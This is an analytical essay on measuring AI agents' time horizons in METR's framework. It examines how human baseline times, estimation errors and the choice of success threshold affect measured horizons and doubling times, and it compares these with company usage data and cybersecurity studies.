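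Timing only the successful attempts can explain part of the shortfall. In the table above, half of the people finish a task that takes the median person eight hours, but METR's method would record its length as 4.1 hours. Even a group that always worked for the full eight hours would therefore have a measured horizon of only 4.1 hours.

The rest of the shortfall probably comes from people who quit early or lacked the right expertise. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a critique that uses METR's human data, gives the baseliners' success curve the parameters a = 2.55 and b = 0.39, which imply that they fail about a quarter of 15-minute tasks. Skilled engineers with hours to spare are unlikely to find so many 15-minute tasks too difficult.

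### Where the agent's curve crosses the human curve

The same critique proposes using the baseliners' failures to define a different time horizon, the task length at which an agent's success curve crosses the human one. The agent is more reliable than people on tasks shorter than this and less reliable on longer ones. The critique argues that METR's 50% threshold has no known connection to how reliable people are. If people complete only a fifth of very long tasks, it makes little sense to require 50% from an agent before calling it human-level.

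Write a and b for the agent's level and slope, as before, and a_h and b_h for the baseliners'. The two curves cross at the task length t for which:

log2(t) = (a − a_h) ÷ (b − b_h)

GPT-5's values are a = 4.1 and b = 0.58. Its curve crosses the baseliners' at 269 minutes, or about 4.5 hours, while its ordinary 50% horizon in the same data is 137 minutes. The table shows the success rates these curves imply. The last column describes a hypothetical group of better-motivated people who complete half of the 16-hour tasks.

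| Task length | GPT-5 | METR's baseliners | Better-motivated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 74% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 56% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| 16 hours | 16% | 22% | 50% |

The idea is attractive because an employer choosing between an agent and a person wants to know which is more likely to complete the job. But the result depends heavily on how hard the people tried. GPT-5's crossing point falls from 4.5 hours to about half an hour when it is compared with the better-motivated group.

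The method gives 444 billion minutes, or about 844,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5 and 440 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If people completed 50% of the 16-hour tasks instead of the fitted 22%, the figures would drop to 35.9 minutes for Claude and 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, putting Claude slightly behind. The critique warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally and concludes that METR needs better human baselines.

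The answer is so unstable because Claude's success rate falls with task length at almost the same pace as the baseliners'. When log-odds of success are plotted against the logarithm of task length, both curves are straight lines, with slopes of about 0.40 for Claude and 0.38 for the baseliners. The lines are nearly parallel, so a small change in either slope moves their crossing point a long way.

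To reproduce the published figure with a slope difference of 0.02, the level difference must be about 0.774. Dividing 0.774 by 0.02 gives 38.7, so the curves cross at 2 to the power 38.7, or roughly 444 billion, minutes. With the same level difference, a slope difference of 0.03 would make them cross at 58 million minutes, or 111 years, and 0.04 would make them cross at about 15 months. If the slopes were equal, the curves would never cross. METR's human data cannot determine the slope to within 0.01, especially when so many failures had little to do with difficulty.

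The crossing point for Claude, 444 billion minutes, is also far outside the range of the data, since no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. At that point, both curves predict success rates of a few in a million.

This instability also affects the trend. The crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. But as the slopes converge, the crossing point grows rapidly towards infinity even if the agent's success rates improve only slightly.

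Nobody has tested how much better people would do if they were more motivated. The critique's adjustment also leaves every human time unchanged, although stronger motivation would probably change those too. People might work faster, which would shorten the times, or finish slowly instead of giving up, which would lengthen them.

Comparing success rates at a fixed task length is safer. On four-hour tasks, GPT-5 succeeds 38% of the time, level with METR's baseliners and well below the hypothetical group's 63%. This comparison still depends on motivation, but a small error in either slope changes it by only a few percentage points.

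### Tasks that nobody timed successfully

METR uses an estimated time for a task if nobody completes it under timed conditions or nobody attempts it. Nguyen and Fithian count estimated times for 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out the one-step tasks and counts measured times for only 96 of the remaining 162, which raises the estimated share to 41%.

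METR estimated the human times for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Barry, who has analysed the data for METR, points out that its public files mark each human time as a "baseline" or an "estimate", so outsiders can separate the two.

Kwa and colleagues mention that METR's estimators could draw on test runs that did not meet the rules for a baseline, and on similar tasks that people had completed. But much of this evidence also comes from people who succeeded, so the estimates may share the bias towards fast finishers.

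*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare check of estimated times against measured ones. The benchmark has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The experts who wrote the tasks also estimated how long a professional would need. Other experts then did 96 of the tasks from scratch, without having written or reviewed them.

The average estimate for these 96 tasks was 1.70 hours and the average measured time was 1.37 hours, so the estimates were on average 0.33 hours (24%) too high. Vidgen and colleagues report an overestimate of 0.45 hours (33%). They seem to have compared the measured time with the average estimate of 1.82 hours for the whole benchmark, which includes 384 tasks that nobody timed.

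An error of 24% would be small by the standards of this debate. If every human time in a suite were too long by that much, a four-hour horizon should be about 3 hours 13 minutes. But the averages don't show how large the errors were on individual tasks, since large errors in opposite directions could cancel out. These were also tasks of an hour or two in fields where the experts had years of practice. It is much harder to estimate the time for a 20-hour programming task that nobody has finished.

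In its March note, METR checked time estimates that had been written down for its own tasks before baseliners completed them. It treated the geometric mean of the successful times as the true length. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of that length, and 80% of individual successful attempts were within a factor of about 3.

A task estimated at 16 hours could thus easily take 4 hours or 64. If METR instead had four successful timings with a geometric mean of 16 hours, the equivalent range would be about 10 to 26 hours. The estimates may be even less accurate than the first range suggests, because METR could check them only on tasks that somebody finished.

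### Why the longest estimates are probably too long

Errors of this size distort the long end of the scale even if the estimates are right on average. METR's suite has more tasks of a few hours than of 20 hours or more, so a task estimated at 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task that somebody overestimated than a longer one that somebody underestimated. METR expects this to make the 50% horizons of the strongest agents too long.

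METR tried two corrections. It first treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. It then added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR puts little weight on the exact figure and says the true reduction could be anything from zero to 60%.

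Picking out the longest of many rough estimates makes hard tasks look too long, whereas leaving out people who give up makes them look too short. These errors need not cancel out, because leaving people out mainly affects measured times and picking the longest mainly affects estimates. An evaluator could check the estimates by choosing ten of the 26 long tasks that have them and paying several people for as many hours as they need to finish each task.

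*BRIDGE* (2026) offers a cheaper way to fill the gaps by estimating human times from the performance of AI models. It calculates each task's difficulty based on which models pass it and which fail. It then uses METR's tasks to estimate how difficulty relates to human time, and applies that relation to benchmarks without exact timings.

This method cannot correct METR's human times because it learns from those times, errors included. It would also have trouble distinguishing a 3-minute task from a 30-minute one, because Nguyen and Fithian found that AI systems have about the same difficulty with both. A task that is easy for people but hard for models would get a long estimated human time, even if a person could finish it in minutes.

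## Whether the baseline changes the growth rate or only the level

Forecasters mostly use time horizons to estimate dates, such as when agents will complete tasks that take people a month. To do this, they need the current horizon and its doubling time. Switching to a faster group of baseliners always shortens the current horizon. Whether it also changes the doubling time depends mainly on whether the speed gap between the two groups grows or shrinks as tasks get longer.

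### The same speed gap on every task

Suppose an agent's horizon on professionals' times is H today and doubles every D months. After m months it is H × 2^(m/D). If experts are k times as fast on every task, the horizon on experts' times is k times shorter:

H × 2^(m/D) ÷ k = H × 2^((m − D log2(k))/D)

The right-hand side is the professionals' trend delayed by D log2(k) months. On a logarithmic chart, the line moves down by log2(k) doublings and keeps its slope. The table converts speed ratios into delays at the recent doubling time of about four months and the long-run one of about seven.

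| Experts' speed compared with professionals | Doublings | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 5 times | 2.3 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |

Whether experts are 5 or 10 times as fast therefore makes a difference of four months at the recent pace. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. But he also argues that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work inside AI companies is widening, which a constant ratio could not produce.

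METR found in 2025 that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning but were increasing about as fast. At four months per doubling, computer use would be roughly two years behind. The self-driving horizon doubled only about 0.6 times a year. These comparisons show that level and growth rate can be independent, but because they change the tasks as well as the people, they don't show that this holds when only the baseline changes.

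### A speed gap that changes with task length

Now suppose that experts are twice as fast as professionals on 15-minute tasks and eight times as fast on 16-hour tasks, with the ratio rising steadily in between. This could happen if experts are fast mainly because they avoid wrong approaches, since a wrong approach wastes minutes on a short task and days on a long one.

If an agent's horizon rises from 15 minutes to 16 hours on professionals' times, it has grown by a factor of 64, or six doublings. On experts' times, the same agent's horizon rises from 7.5 minutes to 2 hours, a factor of 16, or four doublings. If this progress took 24 months, the horizon doubled every four months on professionals' times and every six months on experts' times.

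More generally, let c be the number of times the speed ratio doubles for each doubling of professionals' time. In the example, the ratio doubles twice over six doublings, so c is one third. Each doubling of the horizon on professionals' times adds only 1 − c doublings on experts' times:

doubling time on experts' times = D ÷ (1 − c)

The success curve also gets steeper. Its slope b rises from 0.6 to 0.9, which makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon instead of a fifth. The delay now grows with the horizon instead of staying constant. Measured against experts' times, the agent reaches a 15-minute horizon 6 months later than against professionals' times, and a 16-hour horizon 18 months later.

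The relative gap could also narrow as tasks get longer. METR's trial on its own code is consistent with newcomers taking about 80 minutes longer than insiders, regardless of task length. The table shows how that would affect a horizon that doubles every four months when measured by newcomers' times.

| Month | Horizon on newcomers' times | Horizon on insiders' times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
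| 4 | 3 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 8 | 6 hours | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 12 | 12 hours | 10 hours 40 minutes |

The horizon based on newcomers' times doubles three times, while the one based on insiders' times doubles six times, or once every two months on average. Most of the difference comes from the first four months, when the insider horizon grows tenfold. In the last four months it grows only 2.3-fold. A forecaster who had only insiders' times would see a sharp slowdown, even though the growth rate based on newcomers' times was constant.

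The baseline may also have affected the growth rate on SWE-bench Verified, where annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer who already knows the code. Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from these estimates and found exponential growth, as on METR's own tasks, but with a shorter doubling time. They attribute the difference to the annotations, which they think understate the length of the easier tasks the most.

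METR's six contractor timings support that explanation. From the shortest category of fixes to the category of one to four hours, the annotators' times increase 31-fold, from 3.9 minutes to 120, while the contractors' times increase only fourfold, from 33 minutes to 132. An agent that progressed from one category to the other would therefore gain about five doublings on the annotators' times and two on the contractors'. Six tasks are far too few to correct the trend, but they show that two sets of human times for the same work can imply very different growth rates.

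Nobody has published times from the same experts and the same professionals across tasks from 15 minutes to 16 hours, so the value of c is unknown. It could be positive for skill and negative for context, in which case the two effects on the growth rate would partly cancel out in a baseline of senior engineers who know the codebase.

### Random errors in the human times

Random errors in task times differ from a speed gap because they make some estimates too long and others too short. Some hard tasks then look short and some easy tasks look long, so agents seem to fail too many short tasks and pass too many long ones. This makes the fitted success curve flatter than it should be.

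Suppose that the average task takes an hour and that errors account for a tenth of the variance in the logarithms of the recorded times. Tasks recorded as two doublings longer than average are then really only 1.8 doublings longer, on average. The slope of the success curve falls from 0.6 to about 0.54, while the success rate at one hour stays the same. The table shows the approximate effect on three agents.

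| 50% horizon with exact times | 50% horizon with errors | 80% horizon with exact times | 80% horizon with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 12 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 5 hours | 6 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |

For an agent in the middle of the suite, errors shorten the 80% horizon and leave the 50% horizon alone. For a much stronger agent, they lengthen the 50% horizon and hardly affect the 80% horizon. (The true effect on 80% horizons is slightly more negative, because averaging an S-shaped curve over uncertain task lengths flattens it further.)

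Errors of this kind also exaggerate growth. From the weakest agent in the table to the strongest, the 50% horizon rises by 4.9 doublings with exact times and by almost 5.5 with errors, so a true doubling time of four months would look like 3.6 months.

In its March 2026 note, METR found much the same pattern in its own data. Errors in the human times had little effect on 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5, but they consistently made 80% horizons too short. For the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, correcting these errors cut the 50% horizon by 36% and raised the 80% horizon by only 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. A 50% horizon of about 12 hours is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, so there are few longer tasks to constrain the fitted curve, while an 80% horizon of about an hour is well within the suite's range.

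The correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much error to the human times as they probably already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase.

Part of the problem comes from fitting a separate slope for each model. METR also tried giving all models the same slope, which predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than any of its other methods. With a shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes before any correction for errors, and the correction lowers it by only 6%. After correction, METR's main parametric methods all give a horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. A shared slope therefore seems to work well at limiting the effect of noisy human times, at least for 50% horizons.

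Failures on easy tasks can distort the curve in the same way. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. If a baseliner finished a hard task in ten minutes, agents' failures on it would count as failures on an easy task and could have a surprisingly large effect on the curve at long task lengths.

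By contrast, Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that estimates of 80% horizons are about ten times too long when the model ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Such differences exist. Nguyen and Fithian found that AI systems either passed every run or failed every run on 83% of the tasks they attempted, compared with about 60% expected if length alone determined their chances of success.

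But Moss treats the human times as exact. Some tasks that look unusually hard for their length may have recorded times that are too short. Allowing for this would attribute part of the variation to measurement error, so the adjustment should be smaller than tenfold. The public data give only one human time per task, so it is unclear how much smaller. Even the full factor of ten would delay an 80% milestone by about 13 months at the recent pace, if it applied equally to weak and strong models.

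### How much doubling times move in practice

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler tested the effect on growth directly by replacing METR's exact human times with uncertain ones and carrying that uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times. AI wrote nearly all of the code, which is public.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, or about 1.4 to 2.2 months of progress at the recent pace. A systematic error as large as the spread between baseliners would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or nearly five months of progress.

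These results fit the algebra. Counting failures can more than double the length of one difficult task, but it affects the growth rate only if it changes the horizons of weak and strong models by different percentages. Suppose the weakest model's horizon rose by 28% and the strongest's by 47%. The strongest would gain 15% relative to the weakest, which is a fifth of a doubling in a trend that covers many doublings.

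ErnestScribbler could not test whether harder tasks had stronger baseliners, and has asked METR for the data. Such a pattern would be a length-dependent speed gap within METR's own baseline. If the people who finished 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who finished 15-minute tasks, the slower group would have needed 32 hours for the long ones. The increase from the short tasks to the long ones would then be seven doublings instead of six, and a four-month doubling time would fall to 3.4 months.

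Even a smaller difference in skill would matter. If the first group were 1.6 times as fast as the second, the doubling time would be 10% too long, which is more than any change ErnestScribbler found. A difference of that size is not extreme among professionals with the same job title. To look for it, an analyst would need to know who made each attempt, so that people who had worked on both short and long tasks could be used to link the two sets of tasks. With 140 baseliners and about four attempts each, there may be just enough overlap for a rough answer.

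The choice of tasks seems to affect the growth rate more than the treatment of human times. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time fell by 21% measured since 2023 and by 18% measured since 2024, although METR used the same kind of baseliners. METR describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to task composition. Forecasters who argue about whether METR's contractors were fast enough may therefore be overlooking a larger source of error in the growth rate.

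The human data have a much larger effect when they set the required success rate as well as the task lengths. They set both in the crossing-point horizon of *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, which doubles every 1.9 months. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* checks the sensitivity of its result by assuming that well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks. Under that assumption, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon falls from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes, but the estimated date at which AI reaches human level moves only from early to late 2026. The date is more stable because, when the human and AI success curves are nearly parallel, even a ten-billion-fold change in the horizon corresponds to a small change in the agent's success rates.

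### Long tasks and the acceleration of 2025

In his January note for METR, Kwa argues that errors in the human times barely affect the long-run trend because task lengths span a roughly 10,000-fold range, or 13.3 doublings. If the error grows steadily from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of two on the longest, correcting it adds or removes one doubling, which changes a seven-month doubling time to about 6.5 or 7.6 months.

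Kwa applies the same reasoning to the weakest models, writing that it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. Reaching o3's 110 minutes takes 13.7 doublings from 0.5 seconds and 11.1 from 3 seconds, so a line through those two models alone would have a doubling time about a quarter longer with the 3-second figure. METR fits its trend to many models, so the actual effect is smaller. The result also does not seem to depend on the one-step tasks, which METR's own employees timed. Kwa and colleagues found that the trend from 2023 to 2025 without these tasks agreed with the trend since 2019.

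Tom Cunningham's concern about the acceleration in 2025 is harder to dismiss, because most of the long tasks have estimated lengths and only recent models do well enough on them for those estimates to matter much. Systematic errors in the estimates would distort the latest horizons but barely change older ones.

On METR's first suite, the best horizon rose from 39 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is 2.9 doublings in just under a year, or one every four months. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were half the measured value, the doubling time would be about six months, and most of the acceleration from the long-run pace would disappear. If it were twice the measured value, the doubling time would be three months.

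A twofold error in the estimated lengths of the long tasks would probably have a smaller effect than this, because the curve also depends on shorter tasks. METR's eight-hour cap on task lengths lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. A reduction of that size for Opus 4.5 would lengthen the doubling time over the same year only to 4.2 or 4.4 months. So growth probably still accelerated even if the longest estimates are too high. But six-hour estimates may also be wrong, and the cap doesn't change those.

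Lowering the final model's horizon changes the estimated doubling time less when the trend covers a longer period. METR's larger correction for random errors cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. Before the correction, the horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. The correction raises the doubling time to 5.1 months, an increase of about a tenth. If a forecaster used only one year of data in which the horizon doubled every four months, the same cut to the final model would raise the doubling time by more than a quarter.

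Whether the baseline changes the growth rate matters most for forecasts in which growth keeps getting faster. Kwa notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing the parameter for how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes can move the forecast date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. A tenfold change in the human baseline shifts the date by only 13 months if growth is steady. Moss found four reasonable models that fit METR's data about equally well and give similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts. If the speed gap between human baselines changes with task length, it could bend the historical trend slightly up or down, and existing data may not be good enough to detect the bend.

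### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The algebra so far relies on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026. They estimated each task's difficulty from which of 26 AI systems passed it, and fitted a spline (a flexible curve) that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve can bend but cannot fall as human time increases, and it is the same for all 26 systems.

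The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and rises elsewhere. On held-out tasks, the fitted curves predicted success better than METR's straight line on every measure tested. The improvement came mainly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these systems, the new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

One possible reason for the flat stretch is that people's times on such tasks depend a lot on things that take an agent almost no effort, such as reading the instructions. A task with long instructions might take a person 20 minutes and one with short instructions 5, even though the two are equally hard for a language model. Nguyen and Fithian do not test this explanation, and they assume for their analysis that the human times measure something meaningful and consistent.

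If experts are five times as fast on every task, the flat stretch runs from 24 seconds to 6 minutes on their times. The same multiple can then require different amounts of improvement on experts' and professionals' times, even though the agents and tasks are the same. An increase from 3 to 30 minutes on professionals' times lies entirely within the flat stretch and requires little improvement. On experts' times, that increase corresponds to going from 15 minutes to 2.5 hours for professionals, and tasks get harder over most of that range.

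Converting speed ratios into months also becomes less reliable. A tenfold ratio gives a delay of 13 months only if horizons grow at a constant rate. If experts are ten times as fast as professionals, a task that takes experts 3 minutes takes professionals 30. Agents that cross the flat stretch quickly will therefore reach a 3-minute horizon on experts' times soon after they reach it on professionals' times. The delay in reaching a 30-minute horizon is longer, because agents must first manage tasks that take professionals 5 hours. Today's best agents are well past the flat stretch, so this mainly affects comparisons with models from 2023 and 2024.

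A baseline of experts could in theory remove the flat stretch, but there is no evidence that any group of people works in the way this would require. The experts would have to take about the same time on all the tasks that take professionals between 2 and 30 minutes, which means their speed relative to professionals would have to rise about fifteenfold over that range. Those tasks would then fall close together on the experts' time scale, as they already do in difficulty for AI, and human time would predict agents' results more evenly.

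Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's horizons as closely as possible, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). The scale in minutes still comes from METR's baseliners, because Nguyen and Fithian chose it to match METR's horizons, but the models' relative positions come from their passes and failures. The steady rise on METR's chart is therefore unlikely to be a product of unusual human times in one part of the task suite.

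The choice of baseliners has little effect on the claim that AI systems have improved steadily on METR's tasks. It matters more for the claim that their time horizon doubles every four months, because that figure depends on how much longer the baseliners take on hard tasks than on easy ones. If the baseliners were experts whose advantage grew with task length, the measured doubling time would be longer even though the AI systems' abilities were the same, as in the example in which four months became six.

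The conversion curve ends at about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty must keep rising at the same rate beyond that, and suggest it could level off again or rise more steeply. Kinniment and colleagues have since added much longer tasks. If horizons appear to grow more slowly on these, the agents may be improving less, or difficulty may rise faster with each doubling of human time, or the people who set the times may have been unusually quick. Timing some of the same people on both short and long tasks would help rule out the last explanation.

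## Comparing time horizons from different studies

Time horizons from two studies can differ by a factor of 30 or more, even when both describe the best AI models of the same year. For example, in November 2026 Naam compared METR's scale with everyday work inside AI companies. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on everyday tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 80% horizons he derives on METR's scale are nearly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and just over six hours for Google (41 times as long).

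Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* raised this puzzle earlier, when the best horizons were about an hour. It asked why AI had automated so little work, given that most emails take less than an hour to write and people still write them themselves. Epoch AI accepts that people may underuse AI, but looks for explanations mainly in what the systems can and can't do.

### Where the nine hours and the 16 minutes come from

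Naam's nine hours is an extrapolation. Among the models METR measured, the 80% horizon doubled with each five-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so one can roughly estimate a new model's horizon from its index score without running it on METR's tasks. The last measured horizon Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is less than half the extrapolated figure. If the rule is off by five index points at this level, the ratio of 33 becomes 17 or 66.

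Naam also cites Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's 80% horizons are usually about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons. If Todd's figure is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be about six to eight hours, and the two extrapolations would roughly agree.

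The 16-minute figure comes from records of how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an "agentic classifier", presumably an AI agent that examines each session, decided whether a task had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish.

OpenAI grouped the tasks by "the estimated time a human would take", but didn't state in its September report who or what made the estimates, or which human they refer to. The same classifier may have made them, as Claude did in Anthropic's analysis of two million conversations. The estimates could describe an OpenAI engineer who knows the code or a competent programmer who has never seen it, so it is unclear how much of Naam's ratio comes from a difference in baseline population.

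The comparison also depends on what each study counts as success. In the September data, a task could count as successful even if a human helped, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026) report, from November, gives success rates for agents working on their own, which is closer to METR's rule.

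Suppose agents complete 40% of tasks of some length with occasional help, and half of those successes needed that help, so the unaided success rate is 20%. With a typical METR slope (b = 0.6), going from 40% to 20% shortens the horizon by a factor of about 3. But some interventions only supply a fact that the researcher forgot to mention. Counting those cases as failures is stricter than METR's rule, because METR's instructions are meant to be complete.

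### What a tenfold expertise gap would leave

The highest estimate Naam mentions is that specialists are ten times as fast as METR's baseliners. Even if that were true, METR's scale would still be 3.3 times too long for OpenAI and 4.1 times too long for Google. If time horizons double every four months, those gaps equal about seven and eight months of progress. If specialists are only three times as fast, METR's scale is 11 times too long for OpenAI and 14 times too long for Google.

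Part of the remainder probably comes from requests that no agent could fulfil. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the agents' tools, but did not adjust Google's nine minutes. The adjustment matters a lot at 80% reliability. If a tenth of all requests are impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's usual slope, those impossible requests shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.2, but the 50% horizon by only 1.3. If a fifth were impossible, no agent could exceed 80%. Kwa's January note for METR gives a similar example, in which 2% of a benchmark's tasks are broken and every model's 99% horizon is therefore zero.

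Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. Witkin points out that METR lists automatic scoring among the systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. Kwa adds that AI companies train models extensively on tasks that a program can grade. To avoid overstating real-world ability, METR would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the companies' tasks, which he considers hard.

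Other differences should make the company horizons longer, which makes the gap harder to explain. Researchers can keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail, whereas Kwa says METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two. OpenAI also includes only tasks with a clear outcome, which probably favours well-defined tasks over vague ones.

A single time horizon for "AI research" also averages over kinds of work with different success rates. In the November report, agents working alone succeeded on 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, 35% of jobs launching them, and 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for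 building research infrastructure.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI is automating some components. This is consistent with Naam's broad conclusion that AI has a short time horizon on real work, but it doesn't confirm the nine-minute figure.

### Whether the gap is growing

Naam argues that the gap is also widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. METR's 2025 comparison of domains had left open whether horizons on benchmarks and real tasks differ by a constant factor or grow at different rates.

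OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks estimated to take two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks estimated to take four to eight. The estimates in the table come from placing each band at its geometric midpoint and fitting the type of curve METR uses through each month's two points. The table shows results with a separate slope for each month and with the average slope for both.

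| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, shared slope | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, shared slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

Three of the four doubling times are close to METR's. The slow one appears because the curve became flatter: the log-odds of success fell by 0.69 per doubling of task length in March and by 0.46 in October. The 80% horizons lie far below the two-hour lower limit of the data, so they are much less certain than the 50% horizons. (The October figure of 16 minutes matches Naam's partly by luck, since his includes an upward adjustment.)

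This doesn't refute Naam, who uses OpenAI's monthly series, and someone who needs reliable help with short jobs should care about the 80% horizon. But both the evidence that real-world progress is slow and the size of the gap depend heavily on the choice of success level. Nine hours at 80% corresponds to roughly 44 hours at 50% on METR's scale, which is 18 to 20 times the October values in the table instead of 33. If expertise accounted for a tenfold difference, a factor of only about two would remain. However, METR considers 50% horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks.

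Changes in what researchers delegate could distort all of these growth rates. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the improvement. Suppose monitoring jobs and model-serving code each make up half of the tasks of a given length. At the November success rates, agents would complete 52% of these tasks. If monitoring jobs grew to three quarters of the tasks, agents would complete about 66% without having improved. On METR's usual slope, that increase would nearly double the 50% horizon.

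The mix of uses changed during 2026. Monitoring was among the uses that grew notably from January to August, measured by how much text the agents produced. But OpenAI observed that researchers were also delegating more high-level work, which would push success rates down. The net effect on the trend could be in either direction.

### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity allows a closer comparison because several groups have adapted METR's method to it. AISI timed human experts, but it has only a few human times for its six longest tasks and cautions that other experts might be faster or slower. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested ten professional security experts for a 2026 study, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Both groups compare agents with specialists, whereas Cybench uses the time of the first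 team to finish.

Lyptus Research and AISI found fairly similar growth rates. Lyptus Research found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. In February 2026, AISI estimated that its 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At these more recent rates, the horizon would grow by a factor of 4.3 a year in Lyptus Research's estimate and 5.9 in AISI's.

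AISI's own estimate had changed by more than that. In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time at eight months for both 50% and 80% horizons, or growth by a factor of 2.8 a year. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives eight months for some areas. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months falls outside that range, but the range only accounts for the choice of models and would not show the effect of choosing different experts, tasks or starting dates.

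The horizons themselves are much harder to compare. In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov used competition data to estimate a 50% horizon of about 1.3 hours for agents, measured against the top 1% of teams. Three months later, *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) put the best models at only 6 minutes at the same success level. Lyptus Research then reported about three hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026.

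If these results formed one series, they would mean that agents became 13 times worse in three months and then 30 times better in eight. At the doubling time of about five months in Peters's own trend, the 6-minute horizon would have grown only to about 18 minutes by February 2026. The remaining tenfold difference must come largely from the methods.

The studies' methods differed. Peters combined five benchmarks and gave each model a single attempt at a task. He lists his human time estimates among the study's limitations. Petrov and Volkov's human times included time that teams spent on other challenges. Lyptus Research allowed the models two million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per task, while AISI's February estimate used a limit of 2.5 million. A higher limit can lengthen an agent's horizon without changing the human times.

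### METR's comparison across domains

In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks, including mathematics contests, science questions, programming and computer use. The software and reasoning benchmarks had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, with doubling times of two to six months. But METR had to base its human times on whatever data came with each benchmark.

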